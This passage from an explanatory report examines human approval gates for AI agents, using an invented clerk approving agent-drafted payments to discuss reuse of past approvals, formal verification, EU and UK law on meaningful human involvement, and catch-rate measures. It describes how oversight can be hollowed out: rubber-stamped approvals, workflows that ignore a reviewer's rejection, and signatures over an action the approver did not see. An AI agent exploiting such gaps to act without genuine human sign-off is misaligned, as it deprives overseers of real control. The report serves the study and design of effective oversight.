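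The same records were used to test how much human review the design could save. A company may let the system reuse an earlier decision when the same case comes up again, or let an automatic rule approve certain cases. The test measured how many reviews each method would have skipped and how often its result differed from the person's actual decision.

| Records | Number | Skipped by reuse alone | Skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement among all skipped reviews |
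|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | about 38% |

The translation rule did worst. It skipped review of short passages from subjects considered low-risk if they passed automatic checks of terminology and structure. It skipped an additional 8.21% of all reviews and added 5.20 percentage points of disagreement, so its outcome differed from the recorded human decision in about 63% of the reviews it skipped (5.20 / 8.21). In those cases the translator had edited a text that the rule would have published unchanged.

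An edit doesn't prove that the machine's text was wrong, since translators also change wording for style. A search for typical patterns in the 25,004 disagreements in the translation records, including those from reuse, could label 13.8% of them. In most of these, the translator had smoothed a clumsy phrase or moved a phrase, and the rule's automatic checks covered neither kind of change.

Much of the design remains untested. The evaluation did not include a trial in a working company, a comparison with an existing approval system, a test of credential confinement, or attacks on the adapter. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the evaluation used made-up ones, a quarter of them invalid. The software rejected the invalid ones. The design does not currently cover approvals by more than one person.

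### Valid records without a review

Suppose the company also rents office plants for $310 a month. The clerk examines and approves the September invoice. In October the same supplier sends an invoice for the same amount, with the same account number. If the policy permits reusing an approval, the system can approve this payment without asking the clerk. It first checks that the policy version is the same, that the two cases match on the details the company has chosen to compare, and that the clerk's credentials are still good enough for this kind of payment.

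The system then adds a ledger entry that contains the hash of the October payment and points back to the September decision. The adapter treats this entry like a fresh approval. All four conditions hold and the money goes to the account in the record, but nobody has looked at the October invoice. If the supplier collected the plants in late September, the clerk might have known, but the system won't detect it unless deliveries are among the details it compares.

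Choosing those details is difficult. For translations, *Guarded Commits* compared the original passage, the language pair and the policy version. It left out the machine's draft, so two different drafts of the same passage counted as the same case. Even without the automatic rule, about 32% of the reused decisions (5.35 / 16.79) differed from the person's decision.

The October payment has a record of approval, but no one signed off on it. The clerk's sign-off was in September, for a different payment. An automatic rule is further removed from human sign-off, because the chain of records may end at the rule and never reach a clerk. The manager who wrote the rule can fairly be said to have authorized all such payments in advance, and for rent or office plants that may be all the company needs. But the manager could not have examined an invoice that did not exist yet.

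The guarded-commit contract therefore guarantees that every payment has a valid approval record, but not that a person approved every payment. A company that wants a person to approve every payment has to forbid reusing earlier decisions and applying automatic rules to payments. The design allows this because the policy specifies which automation is permitted for each kind of action. The ledger also records whether a decision came from a person, an earlier decision or a rule, so an auditor can count how many payments a person reviewed.

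### EMILIA's model-checked approvals

EMILIA is a commercial protocol that requires a person's signature before an agent takes an irreversible action. EMILIA Protocol's *We formally verified an AI-safety protocol* (2026) reports 26 theorems in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from state to state, and 15 assertions in Alloy, a tool that searches small configurations for counterexamples. Two of the properties it lists are that each sign-off is tied to one exact request and that nobody can reuse it. Three of the Alloy assertions failed during development, and the company says these failures revealed real gaps in the protocol.

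The company also acknowledges that its theorems concern a model of the protocol, so the software may still have bugs, and that they prove nothing about the language model's reasoning.

In the protocol's draft standard, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the approver's device signs a hash of the proposed action. The signature shows that a registered key was used to approve the action, but another part of the system has to establish whose key it is. Schrock considers the gravest risk to be that the approver signs the hash of one action while believing it to be another, because the signature doesn't prove what appeared on the screen. The draft offers ways to make the display more trustworthy, but it states that even a verified display would not show that the approver understood the action.

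*Guarded Commits* has the same limit. It states that a valid record does not establish that "the reviewer, policy, or automation rule made the correct decision". If the furniture invoice is a forgery and the clerk approves it, all four conditions will still hold, and the adapter will pay the forger the amount the clerk approved.

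## What makes a human sign-off meaningful

A forged invoice can pass every control described so far, because the clerk approved exactly the payment that the company then made. People who rely on approval gates therefore want the approval to be "meaningful", a word that lawmakers and philosophers also use. A sign-off is meaningful in this sense if it meets three conditions:

- The person could have stopped the action by refusing.
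- The person had enough information and understanding to tell whether the action was acceptable.
- The person decided on that basis, so a fault visible in the information would probably have led to a refusal.

The last condition is that the clerk would probably have noticed and refused an incorrect invoice. For example, approving a correct invoice for $4,200 is meaningful only if the clerk would probably have noticed and refused one for $42,000. The condition doesn't require certainty because clerks can make honest mistakes.

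### Presence, authority and accountability

Requiring a person's approval is easier than meeting these conditions. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish between a person who acts as a gate and one who acts as a switch. A clerk is a gate if a payment waits for the clerk's approval, and a switch if the payment goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk vetoes it. The clerk is a gate "however routine" the approval is, but Baum and Laux add that clicking "approve" every time without genuine judgment is not oversight.

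Authority means that a refusal takes effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes reviews that record a rejection while the software can still carry out the action. The four n8n workflows that ignored a reviewer's "Reject" had this defect. A clerk can also lack authority for reasons outside the software, such as a manager who reverses every refusal. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that a company can keep human review in name while the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A clerk who does have full authority may still never refuse an action.

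Accountability concerns who must answer for the payment afterwards. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, treat it as a relation between an actor and the forum it answers to, and separate it from transparency and legal liability. The audit table makes the clerk accountable by recording a name, whether or not the clerk read the invoice. Accountability without the other conditions can be unfair. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. For example, a company might blame its clerk for paying a forged invoice that the approval screen never showed.

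### GDPR Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Some rights under European data protection law depend on whether human involvement in a decision is real or only apparent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The payment to the furniture supplier would normally fall outside Article 22, but suppose the company also uses an agent to screen job applicants, and a recruiter must approve each rejection.

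Under the European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, the recruiter's click alone does not stop the decision from being "solely" automated, though a literal reading of the article might suggest that it does. The Dutch data protection authority quotes the guidelines in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025): a company cannot escape the rules by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated under the guidelines. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

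The Dutch consultation paper noted that nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority's July 2025 guidance says assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A recruiter who sees only the agent's score of 34 out of 100 cannot do this. With access to the application, the recruiter might notice that the agent missed four years of relevant work abroad.

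These rules may change. A separate EU proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

Under section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 22A*). The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it allows the government to specify by regulation which cases count.

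According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system. A company may now make many significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but it must tell people about each decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the new test. In the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary, the main requirements are that the person has genuine power to make the decision, understands what the system's output is based on, and can question that output or decide differently. Rubber-stamping a recommendation is not enough. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the reviewer should also be trained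 to understand the system's limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not by itself count as involvement, because it happens before there is a real decision to influence.

The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions without realizing it.

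### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts from the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Recruitment systems can belong to this class, while an agent that pays furniture invoices probably does not. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In particular, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

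- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, two people must also separately confirm each match, with some exceptions.

This list covers most of what the recruiter needs to make a meaningful decision, but it only describes what the system must enable the recruiter to do. Even if a well-designed screen shows the full application, the reasons for the score and a warning about automation bias, the recruiter can still approve every rejection without reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.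 For example, a warning will not help much if the recruiter has to approve 300 rejections in one morning.

Baum and Laux nevertheless consider Article 14 potentially stronger than Article 22. Article 14 is about whether people can oversee the system effectively, while Article 22, as worded, is about whether a person took part in the decision. A person who only clicks may therefore appear to satisfy Article 22.

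Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, and Chaturvedi and colleagues write that the duties have applied since then. Most systems already on the market when the requirements begin will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

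### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They conclude that overseers are effective only if they have sufficient causal power, suitable epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or the consequences of what it does. The clerk has it if pressing "Refuse" stops the payment. Epistemic access is the ability to know the relevant facts, so the clerk needs the invoice, the purchase order, and enough experience to spot a suspicious invoice. Self-control is the capacity to act on one's own considered judgment. A clerk exhausted after nine hours of approvals may lack it despite having the other two.

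Of the conditions, the legal texts come closest to omitting fitting intentions. A clerk who earns a bonus for clearing the queue quickly may have a working button, the right documents and a clear head, but little intention of looking for bad payments. A clerk working with the forger has the wrong intention. Both could satisfy the ICO's requirements of authority, understanding and the ability to override.

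Sterz and colleagues connect these conditions to moral responsibility, arguing that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. The clerk who helps the forger is responsible for the payment but lacks fitting intentions, so does not oversee it effectively. A clerk whose refusals have no effect isn't responsible for the payment, even with good intentions.

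### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed another influential account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, where autonomous weapons and self-driving cars were among their main concerns. They draw on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people have the control needed for responsibility when their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to systems of people and machines to derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

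The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. In the accounts pipeline, a change to a supplier's bank details is a reason to stop and check. The pipeline tracks that reason if the change triggers a check by the clerk or by software. If the clerk approves everything and no other step looks at bank details, the pipeline doesn't track the reason.

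The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A name in the audit table isn't enough. If the clerk is a temporary worker who was told to "press the green button when it appears", the company has to look for someone else, such as the manager who set up the gate.

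The whole arrangement has to meet both conditions, so a pipeline could meet them without anyone approving individual payments, and could fail to meet them even with a clerk at every approval step.

### Green's review of oversight policies

All these accounts describe what a reviewer should be able to do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines whether people can do it. It surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and finds three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, emphasizing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input.

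Green concluded that the available evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them. As a second flaw, which follows from the first, Green found that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm. In earlier experiments by Green and Chen, which Baum and Laux cite, giving people algorithmic risk assessments sometimes made their decisions less accurate or less fair, even though the people formally made the decisions.

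Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification.

This conclusion concerns government algorithms and the evidence available in 2022, so it leaves open whether a clerk can review payments. But Green's demand for evidence applies equally to approval gates. If a company calls its gate meaningful, it should be able to show that its reviewers stop bad actions.

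### Catch rate and false refusal rate

Two numbers make this claim testable. The catch rate *c* is the share of payments that ought to be refused that the clerk does refuse. The false refusal rate *f* is the share of acceptable payments that the clerk refuses. If the clerk's judgment works, a bad payment should be likelier to meet a refusal than a good one:

*c* > *f*.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 payments should be refused. A clerk refuses 14 of these and 39 of the 980 good ones, so the catch rate is 70% and the false refusal rate is about 4%. Of the 947 payments the clerk approves, 6 are bad, so the clerk's review has reduced the share of bad payments from 2% to about 0.6%.

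In general, if a share *b* of all payments is bad, the share of bad ones among the approved payments is

*b*(1 − *c*) / [*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

Provided there are both good and bad payments and the clerk approves some, this is smaller than *b* exactly when *c* > *f*. An approval is therefore evidence that the payment is good if and only if *c* > *f*. If the two rates are equal, the formula reduces to *b*, and an approved payment is as likely to be bad as an unreviewed one.

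Gaube and colleagues describe a similar standard. They assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this. People can take over when the AI system fails, detect its errors, or rely on it appropriately, which means intervening when it is wrong and trusting it when it works well. Appropriate reliance requires both a high catch rate and a low false refusal rate.

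A clerk can pass the test for poor reasons. Suppose the clerk refuses any invoice that arrives after 5 p.m., and forgers send theirs in the evening. The catch rate will be higher than the false refusal rate until the forgers change their hours. A clerk who refuses suppliers with foreign names might also beat chance in some months, and the company would have good reason to object. To detect such cases, someone has to ask the clerk why they refused the invoices.

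A script that compares invoices with purchase orders could also pass, although no person would have judged anything. The rates also don't show who is responsible for a missed forgery or whether the clerk could have found it. They count all bad payments equally, so a clerk who catches nineteen $50 errors and misses one $400,000 error has a catch rate of 95%.

The test also cannot show whether a particular approval was meaningful. A clerk with a catch rate of 90% may still have approved a furniture invoice without looking at it. The rates describe the clerk's decisions as a group, so a supplier or auditor concerned with one payment learns only how reliable the clerk usually is.

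Finally, somebody has to know which payments were bad. If the company never discovers a forgery, it will count the forged invoice as a good payment that the clerk correctly approved, so the measured catch rate will be too high.

### Five clerks

The table below applies the test and the other accounts to difficult cases involving invented clerks. The first row covers a month with 80 payments, and each of the other rows covers 1,000 payments, 20 of them bad.

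| Clerk | Bad payments refused | Good payments refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything in a month with no bad payments | None to refuse | 0 of 80 |
| Reads carefully and sometimes errs | 14 of 20 | 39 of 980 |
| Refuses at random | 2 of 20 | 98 of 980 |
| Refuses everything | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 |
| Relies on a reliable automated check | 19 of 20 | 10 of 980 |

The clerk who approves everything made no mistakes that month, but has no catch rate because there were no bad payments to catch. If 2% of payments are bad and they occur independently, about one in five months with 80 payments will have no bad ones (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20). In such a month, the record would be the same whether the clerk read every invoice or none. Baum and Laux discuss the related case of a supervisor who watches closely and has no reason to intervene. They regard this as a real contribution, because the supervisor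 would have prevented a defective result if one had arisen. The company can check whether its clerk would do the same with a seeded test, in which it places a known bad request among the real ones.

The careful clerk approved six bad payments. Suppose one was a forgery with a convincing letterhead, and the clerk compared it with the purchase order for four minutes before approving it. That sign-off was meaningful despite the result, because the clerk could have refused, had relevant information and used it. The same habits caught 14 other bad payments. The sign-off would not have been meaningful if nothing the clerk could see or look up distinguished the forgery from a real invoice. The clerk would then have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the company would need to provide better information, since more effort from the clerk would not have helped.

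A clerk who refuses 10% of payments at random stops good and bad ones at the same rate, so an approval gives no information about whether a payment is good. The clerk could still look useful over a short period, because in a month with three bad payments the chance of stopping at least one is 27%. This example also shows why influence on the result is too weak a criterion by itself. The refusals change which payments go out, so the clerk has more than a token effect, but the European guidelines also require the reviewer to consider the relevant data, and this clerk considers none of it.

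The clerk who refuses every payment catches every bad one, so a company that measured only catch rates would rank this clerk first. But the clerk's false refusal rate is also 100%, so the refusals don't distinguish bad payments from good ones. Refusing everything is sometimes sensible. If the clerk learns that someone has taken control of the agent, stopping all its payments for the day is a good decision about the agent, even though the clerk hasn't judged the individual invoices. Article 14 expressly includes the ability to decide not to use a system.

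The clerk who relies on an automated check has the best results. Suppose the check compares each account number with an independent register, and the clerk always follows its recommendation. The clerk chose this method after comparing the check's results with several months of known errors. A script that followed the same recommendations would have the same catch rate and false refusal rate, so these rates can't measure what the clerk adds.

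A clerk who understands the check knows that it can't detect an invoice for furniture that never arrived, and would examine the payment if the warehouse reported a missing delivery. Someone with automation bias would tend to accept the green light despite the report. If the clerk would examine the payment, Sterz and colleagues' conditions seem to be met, and the clerk's reliance on the check is appropriate in Gaube and colleagues' sense.

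The European guidelines are harder to satisfy. The clerk can change the result but in practice always follows the check, which resembles the guidelines' example of someone who routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the outcome. Baum and Laux also hold that effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system under review. This clerk independently assessed the check, but not each payment. Whether that is enough depends on whether the company wants a person to judge the method or every invoice.

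### Where the accounts disagree

The same difficulty arises with the manager who wrote a rule that automatically approves routine payments, such as the rent for office plants. A designer can meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, so the outcome may trace back to the manager. Baum and Laux also recognize a form of human control in which people set limits in advance and revise them after seeing the results. But under the ICO's draft guidance, designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions. If the company used a similar rule to reject job applicants, the manager might be answerable for every rejection, yet each one would probably still be a solely automated decision under UK law.

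The accounts also differ on whether a required approver can be an overseer. Baum and Laux define overseers as people who stand outside the normal decision process and can intervene in it, whereas the clerk's approval is a step in that process. The same person can hold both roles, but someone who has to keep payments moving may find it hard to examine the process critically. Where no one else is available for the frontline role, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, count correcting individual AI outputs before they cause harm as real-time oversight, and give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient.

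Another disagreement is that Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, whereas the criteria in the ICO's draft guidance, as the law firms summarize it, are the reviewer's authority, training and understanding. A well-trained recruiter with full authority who reads every application but rarely spots the agent's mistakes could meet the ICO's criteria and still prevent little harm.

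## Why a proof about the gate does not extend to the reviewer's judgment

The proofs about coverage, fresh approval and binding describe when the software lets a payment through. No proof about the gate, however strong, can reveal anything about how the clerk answers, which is what catch rates and false refusal rates measure. A short argument shows this, using definitions from published papers on process models and security. The papers don't apply them to reviewers, so the conclusion about the clerk is an inference from those definitions and not a published theorem.

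The argument has three premises:

1. A process model treats the clerk's answer as a free choice, so both answers are possible whatever the request contains.
2. A verified safety property holds on every trace of the model.
3. Replacing the clerk with a button that always approves removes some traces and adds none.

The verified property therefore still holds after the replacement, so proving it does not show whether the reviewer is the button or a clerk who reads the invoices.

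### The clerk as a free choice

Workflow nets and workflow graphs both let the clerk approve or refuse every request, and a search of the graph follows both answers. Xavier and colleagues point out that such a search covers more runs than the real system has, because it also follows branches that a condition or a language model's decision would rule out. This is a strength because, if the search finds no violation, the rule holds whatever the clerk answers.

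*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a system in which people draw a workflow as a diagram and the software runs the diagram itself. Each step belongs to a lane, such as the software's own logic, an outside system, an AI model or a person. Only some lanes are open to proof. In the others, including the human lane, a step's outcome comes from outside and the software must record it in an event log. Morris and colleagues write that these steps "are not proven correct", and they treat the logged outcomes as assumptions. When someone replays a run, the software reads the person's answer from the log and doesn't ask again.

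Their medical example shows how little such a diagram represents about the reviewer. Patients take a screening test for cognitive impairment, and a step called "Further testing recommended?" determines whether they go on to a fuller assessment. The step is in the healthcare provider's lane, but its code only checks whether the patient's record has a tag marking the screening as positive. The workflow continues the same way whether a doctor studied the result for ten minutes or a background program added the tag.

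An early version of GraphFlow handled 8,728 patients at three clinics in 2025. It did not include the proof system, which was still under development when the paper appeared.

### Replacing the clerk with a button

Let *T* be the set of traces that the model allows, and *P* the set of traces that comply with the rule. The engineer has proved that *T* ⊆ *P*. Let *B* be the traces in which every request gets the answer "approve". The model already allowed approval at every request, so *B* is part of *T*, and

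*B* ⊆ *T* ⊆ *P*.

In the original accounts pipeline, the button removes the trace in which the clerk refuses. In the other two traces, an approval still comes before the transfer. In the version that sends failed transfers back to the clerk, the button approves again after each failure, so the fresh-approval rule also holds.

The argument also applies beyond safety properties. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) note in *Hyperproperties* that removing traces never invalidates a "trace property", meaning any requirement that each trace meets or breaks on its own. For example, "every run eventually ends" is a liveness property of the original pipeline, and it still holds after the replacement.

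The button doesn't have to be a machine. A clerk who presses "Approve" at every request produces the same traces.

Nor does the proof make careful review more likely. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that the clerk reads the invoices. If the pipeline is built correctly, the proof succeeds in either case:

P(proof succeeds | clerk reads) = P(proof succeeds | clerk doesn't read) = 1.

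By Bayes' rule, the auditor's estimate should stay at 60%. The auditor might reasonably suspect that a company that pays for formal verification also trains its clerks well, but nothing in the proof supports that guess.

Software testers also deliberately replace the reviewer with simulated decisions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) presents a method for specifying and testing companies' agents. It offers no proofs, but it includes two automatic checks of an approval gate. One confirms that the run halts before it has any outside effect and saves its state. The other resumes the run with a simulated approval and a simulated rejection, and confirms that the software responds correctly to each. A gate could pass both checks without a human reviewer.

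Song tests the agent's own decisions on cases that experts have labeled with the correct outcome, and the agent passes a case only if it succeeds in all of *k* repeated trials. The gate test needs no labeled cases because the software should stop after a rejection whatever the request was about. A test of the clerk would need labeled cases, as the agent's test does.

### Why judgment involves more than one run

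A clerk who exercises judgment approves good payments and refuses bad ones, and a single run can't show both. If the clerk approves a correct $4,200 invoice, that run doesn't show whether the clerk would have refused an incorrect one for $42,000.

An engineer could mark each payment in the model as good or bad and require the clerk to refuse every bad one. This rule is a safety property, and the button violates it. The model violates it too, because its clerk may approve any payment, so the engineer cannot prove that the rule holds. The rule also describes judgment poorly, because a clerk can satisfy it by refusing every payment, and a careful clerk violates it by missing one convincing forgery.

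Clarkson and Schneider developed a theory of requirements that no single run can settle. While a trace property only has to contain all of the system's traces, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if its traces, taken together, form one of those sets:

- Trace property *P*: *T* ⊆ *P*
- Hyperproperty *H*: *T* ∈ *H*

One of their examples is a limit on response times. "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is not, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Similarly, whether one missed forgery is acceptable depends on how many other forgeries the clerk caught. The test *c* > *f*, which requires the catch rate to exceed the false refusal rate, is therefore a hyperproperty.

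Enough fast runs can still bring down the mean response time, however slow the earlier runs were. Similarly, no finite list of mistakes strictly rules out that a clerk's catch rate will exceed the false refusal rate in the long run, so an auditor can only estimate the two rates from a sample.

Another example is noninterference, a security rule for systems that hold secrets. It requires that commands from users with access to the secrets not affect what other users see. Checking this means comparing runs with and without those commands. Judgment requires roughly the opposite, because the clerk's answer should depend on whether the invoice is good or bad.

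Removing traces can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit on any run. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but removing every run except those that output the secret bit leaves a program that always reveals it. A hyperproperty can therefore separate a careful clerk from the button, which no trace property of the model can do. The table applies four requirements to the model and to two clerks, assuming that both good and bad payments arrive.

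| Requirement | Model with a free choice | Clerk who always approves | Careful clerk who sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment goes out before an approval | Met | Met | Met |
| At least one good payment is approved and one bad payment refused | Met | Not met | Met |
| A good and a bad payment never get the same answer | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| The catch rate exceeds the false refusal rate | Undefined, since the model has no frequencies | Not met | Met |

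The second requirement excludes the button, and an engineer can prove that the model meets it. But the model meets it only because the clerk in the model may give any answer to any payment. A real clerk produces some of the model's runs, and whether the requirement still holds depends on which ones. The auditor would already have to know how the clerk behaves to tell. Even a clerk who answers at random would probably meet the requirement.

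Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty subset-closed if removing traces never breaks it. A proof about the model carries over to a clerk we know nothing about only if the requirement is subset-closed. Any such requirement that holds for the model also holds for the button.

### Proving that the clerk can refuse

Engineers can prove that refusal is always possible, and this does exclude the button. Computation tree logic, a language for statements about the different ways a run can continue, expresses it as

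AG(ask → EF refuse).

The formula requires that whenever the clerk receives a request, at least one continuation leads to a refusal. With the button in place, no continuation does. Soundness also excludes the button, because it requires every transition to fire in at least one run, and "Clerk refuses" never would.

Researchers have proved similar statements about real devices. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes a study of a medical syringe pump. Campos and Harrison modeled 54 states of the pump's interface and proved that a user can get from each of them to every other. As Bolton and colleagues note, analyses of this type contain no model of the user, so they show what the controls allow but not what a nurse will do with them.

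A proof that refusal is possible has the same limit. It shows that the "Refuse" button works, but it holds equally for a clerk who presses the button whenever an invoice looks wrong and a clerk who never presses it, because both use the same interface.

### Models of people who make mistakes

The simplest model of a person is a free choice, but researchers have built more detailed ones. Bolton and colleagues review some models that describe a person's tasks and others that describe how the person decides what to do. In one study of a cash machine, the modeled customer wants cash and the card back, but may leave after getting the cash. A theorem prover found a run in which the customer leaves without the card. The researchers changed the machine to return the card before paying out, and proved that customers who follow the modeled rules would no longer leave without it.

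Real customers may not follow those rules. Bolton and colleagues warn that verification with an invalid model can miss real problems and report false ones. Some of the models they review include habituation, impatience or cognitive load, and others allow a fixed maximum number of slips. They found little or no work on deriving workload or trust from such analyses, although both probably matter for a clerk with forty requests waiting.

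*Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) studies a situation similar to the approval gate. A customer enters a bank transfer on a computer that an attacker controls. The bank sends the details it received to the customer's trusted device, and the customer presses OK if the details are correct. The researchers analyzed this procedure with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols or proves that there are none.

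Tamarin proved that the bank accepts only transfers the customer requested, provided the customer is infallible and follows every step. It found an attack when the customer is untrained and may do anything: the attacker submits a different transfer, the device displays it, and the customer presses OK without reading it.

Basin and colleagues then tried to make the customer read the screen. The device now displayed a fresh code beside the transfer, and the customer had to enter the code to confirm. Tamarin still found an attack, because an untrained customer can copy the code and ignore the transfer. The proof succeeded only when the researchers assumed the customer compares each displayed transfer with the intended one. Three other protocols, including an extended version of Google's two-step login, needed the same assumption.

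For the clerk, the purchase order stands in for the intended transfer. An engineer could prove that if the clerk compares every payment with its purchase order, only matching payments go out. The company could use this proof to decide what to teach its clerks, but the auditor would still have to find out whether they make the comparison every time.

Basin and colleagues order people by the system behaviors they make possible. An untrained person allows the most, and each rule a person reliably follows removes some. A result proved for an untrained person therefore holds for everyone, including a clerk who always approves. Stronger results need assumptions about the person. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* similarly uses a lattice of human threat models that researchers check one by one. By contrast, according to *X Men*, a paper on security procedures involving people, standard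 tools treat human users as honest processes that follow the specification. If the specification told clerks to refuse bad invoices, such a tool would assume from the start that the clerks had good judgment.

One protocol in Basin and colleagues' study, Phoolproof, protected even untrained customers. In the version they analyzed, the customer enters the transfer directly on the trusted device, so there is nothing to review. An agent pipeline can't do the same without defeating its purpose, which is to have the agent draft the payment.

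A model can also use probabilities, for example to represent a clerk who tires during the day. Suppose four of a day's 200 requests are bad, two in each half of the day. If the model gives the clerk a catch rate of 90% in the first half and 50% in the second, an average of 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 bad payments get through. With catch rates of 60% and 10%, the average is 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. A model checker can calculate both figures correctly, but the company would have to measure its clerks' catch rates to know which one applies.

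### Requiring the clerk to open the invoice

Instead of modeling the clerk's mind, a company could add steps to the process. The engineer inserts "Open invoice" and proves the rule

¬approve W open,

so that no approval happens until the clerk has opened the file. The simple button now breaks the rule. A slightly more elaborate one, which opens the file, closes it and approves, complies. If the company also requires a written reason, this button can enter "Matches purchase order" every time. The same applies to any list of acts that the model can record. As long as the clerk may approve after completing them, there is a button that completes them and approves.

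Basin and colleagues' code, from a published protocol, has the same limit. Entering it proves that someone read the code, but not that they read the transfer.

Some required acts establish more than others. Suppose the clerk has to type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the purchase order, and the software compares them with the proposed payment. If a forger has put a different account number on the invoice, the comparison will almost certainly stop the payment. But the clerk only supplies the digits, so the check doesn't show whether the clerk would have questioned an invoice for furniture that never arrived. Required acts may also make clerks more attentive, but finding out would take experiments, not a proof.

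### Logics that compare runs

Ordinary temporal logic describes one run at a time, so a more expressive logic might seem to be the answer. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced two logics, HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, that can refer to several runs at once. With such a logic, an engineer could require that a good and a bad payment never get the same answer:

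for all runs π and π′, if good(π) and bad(π′), then answer(π) ≠ answer(π′).

Clarkson and Schneider also show how to check some hyperproperties with ordinary methods. If a violation never involves more than *k* traces, an engineer can run *k* copies of the system side by side and check a safety property of the combination. Two copies are enough here, because the clerk has failed to distinguish a good payment from a bad one if both get the same answer.

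Suppose one copy of the accounts pipeline receives the $4,200 invoice and the other the $42,000 invoice. The search immediately finds a violation in which the clerk approves both. There is nothing wrong with the logic. The model allows this pair of runs because it contains no information about how the clerk chooses an answer. To do better, any formal method would need four inputs:

- which payments are bad;
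- what the clerk can see when deciding;
- how the clerk's answer depends on what is there to see, as a rule or as probabilities;
- evidence that this describes the actual clerk under normal working conditions.

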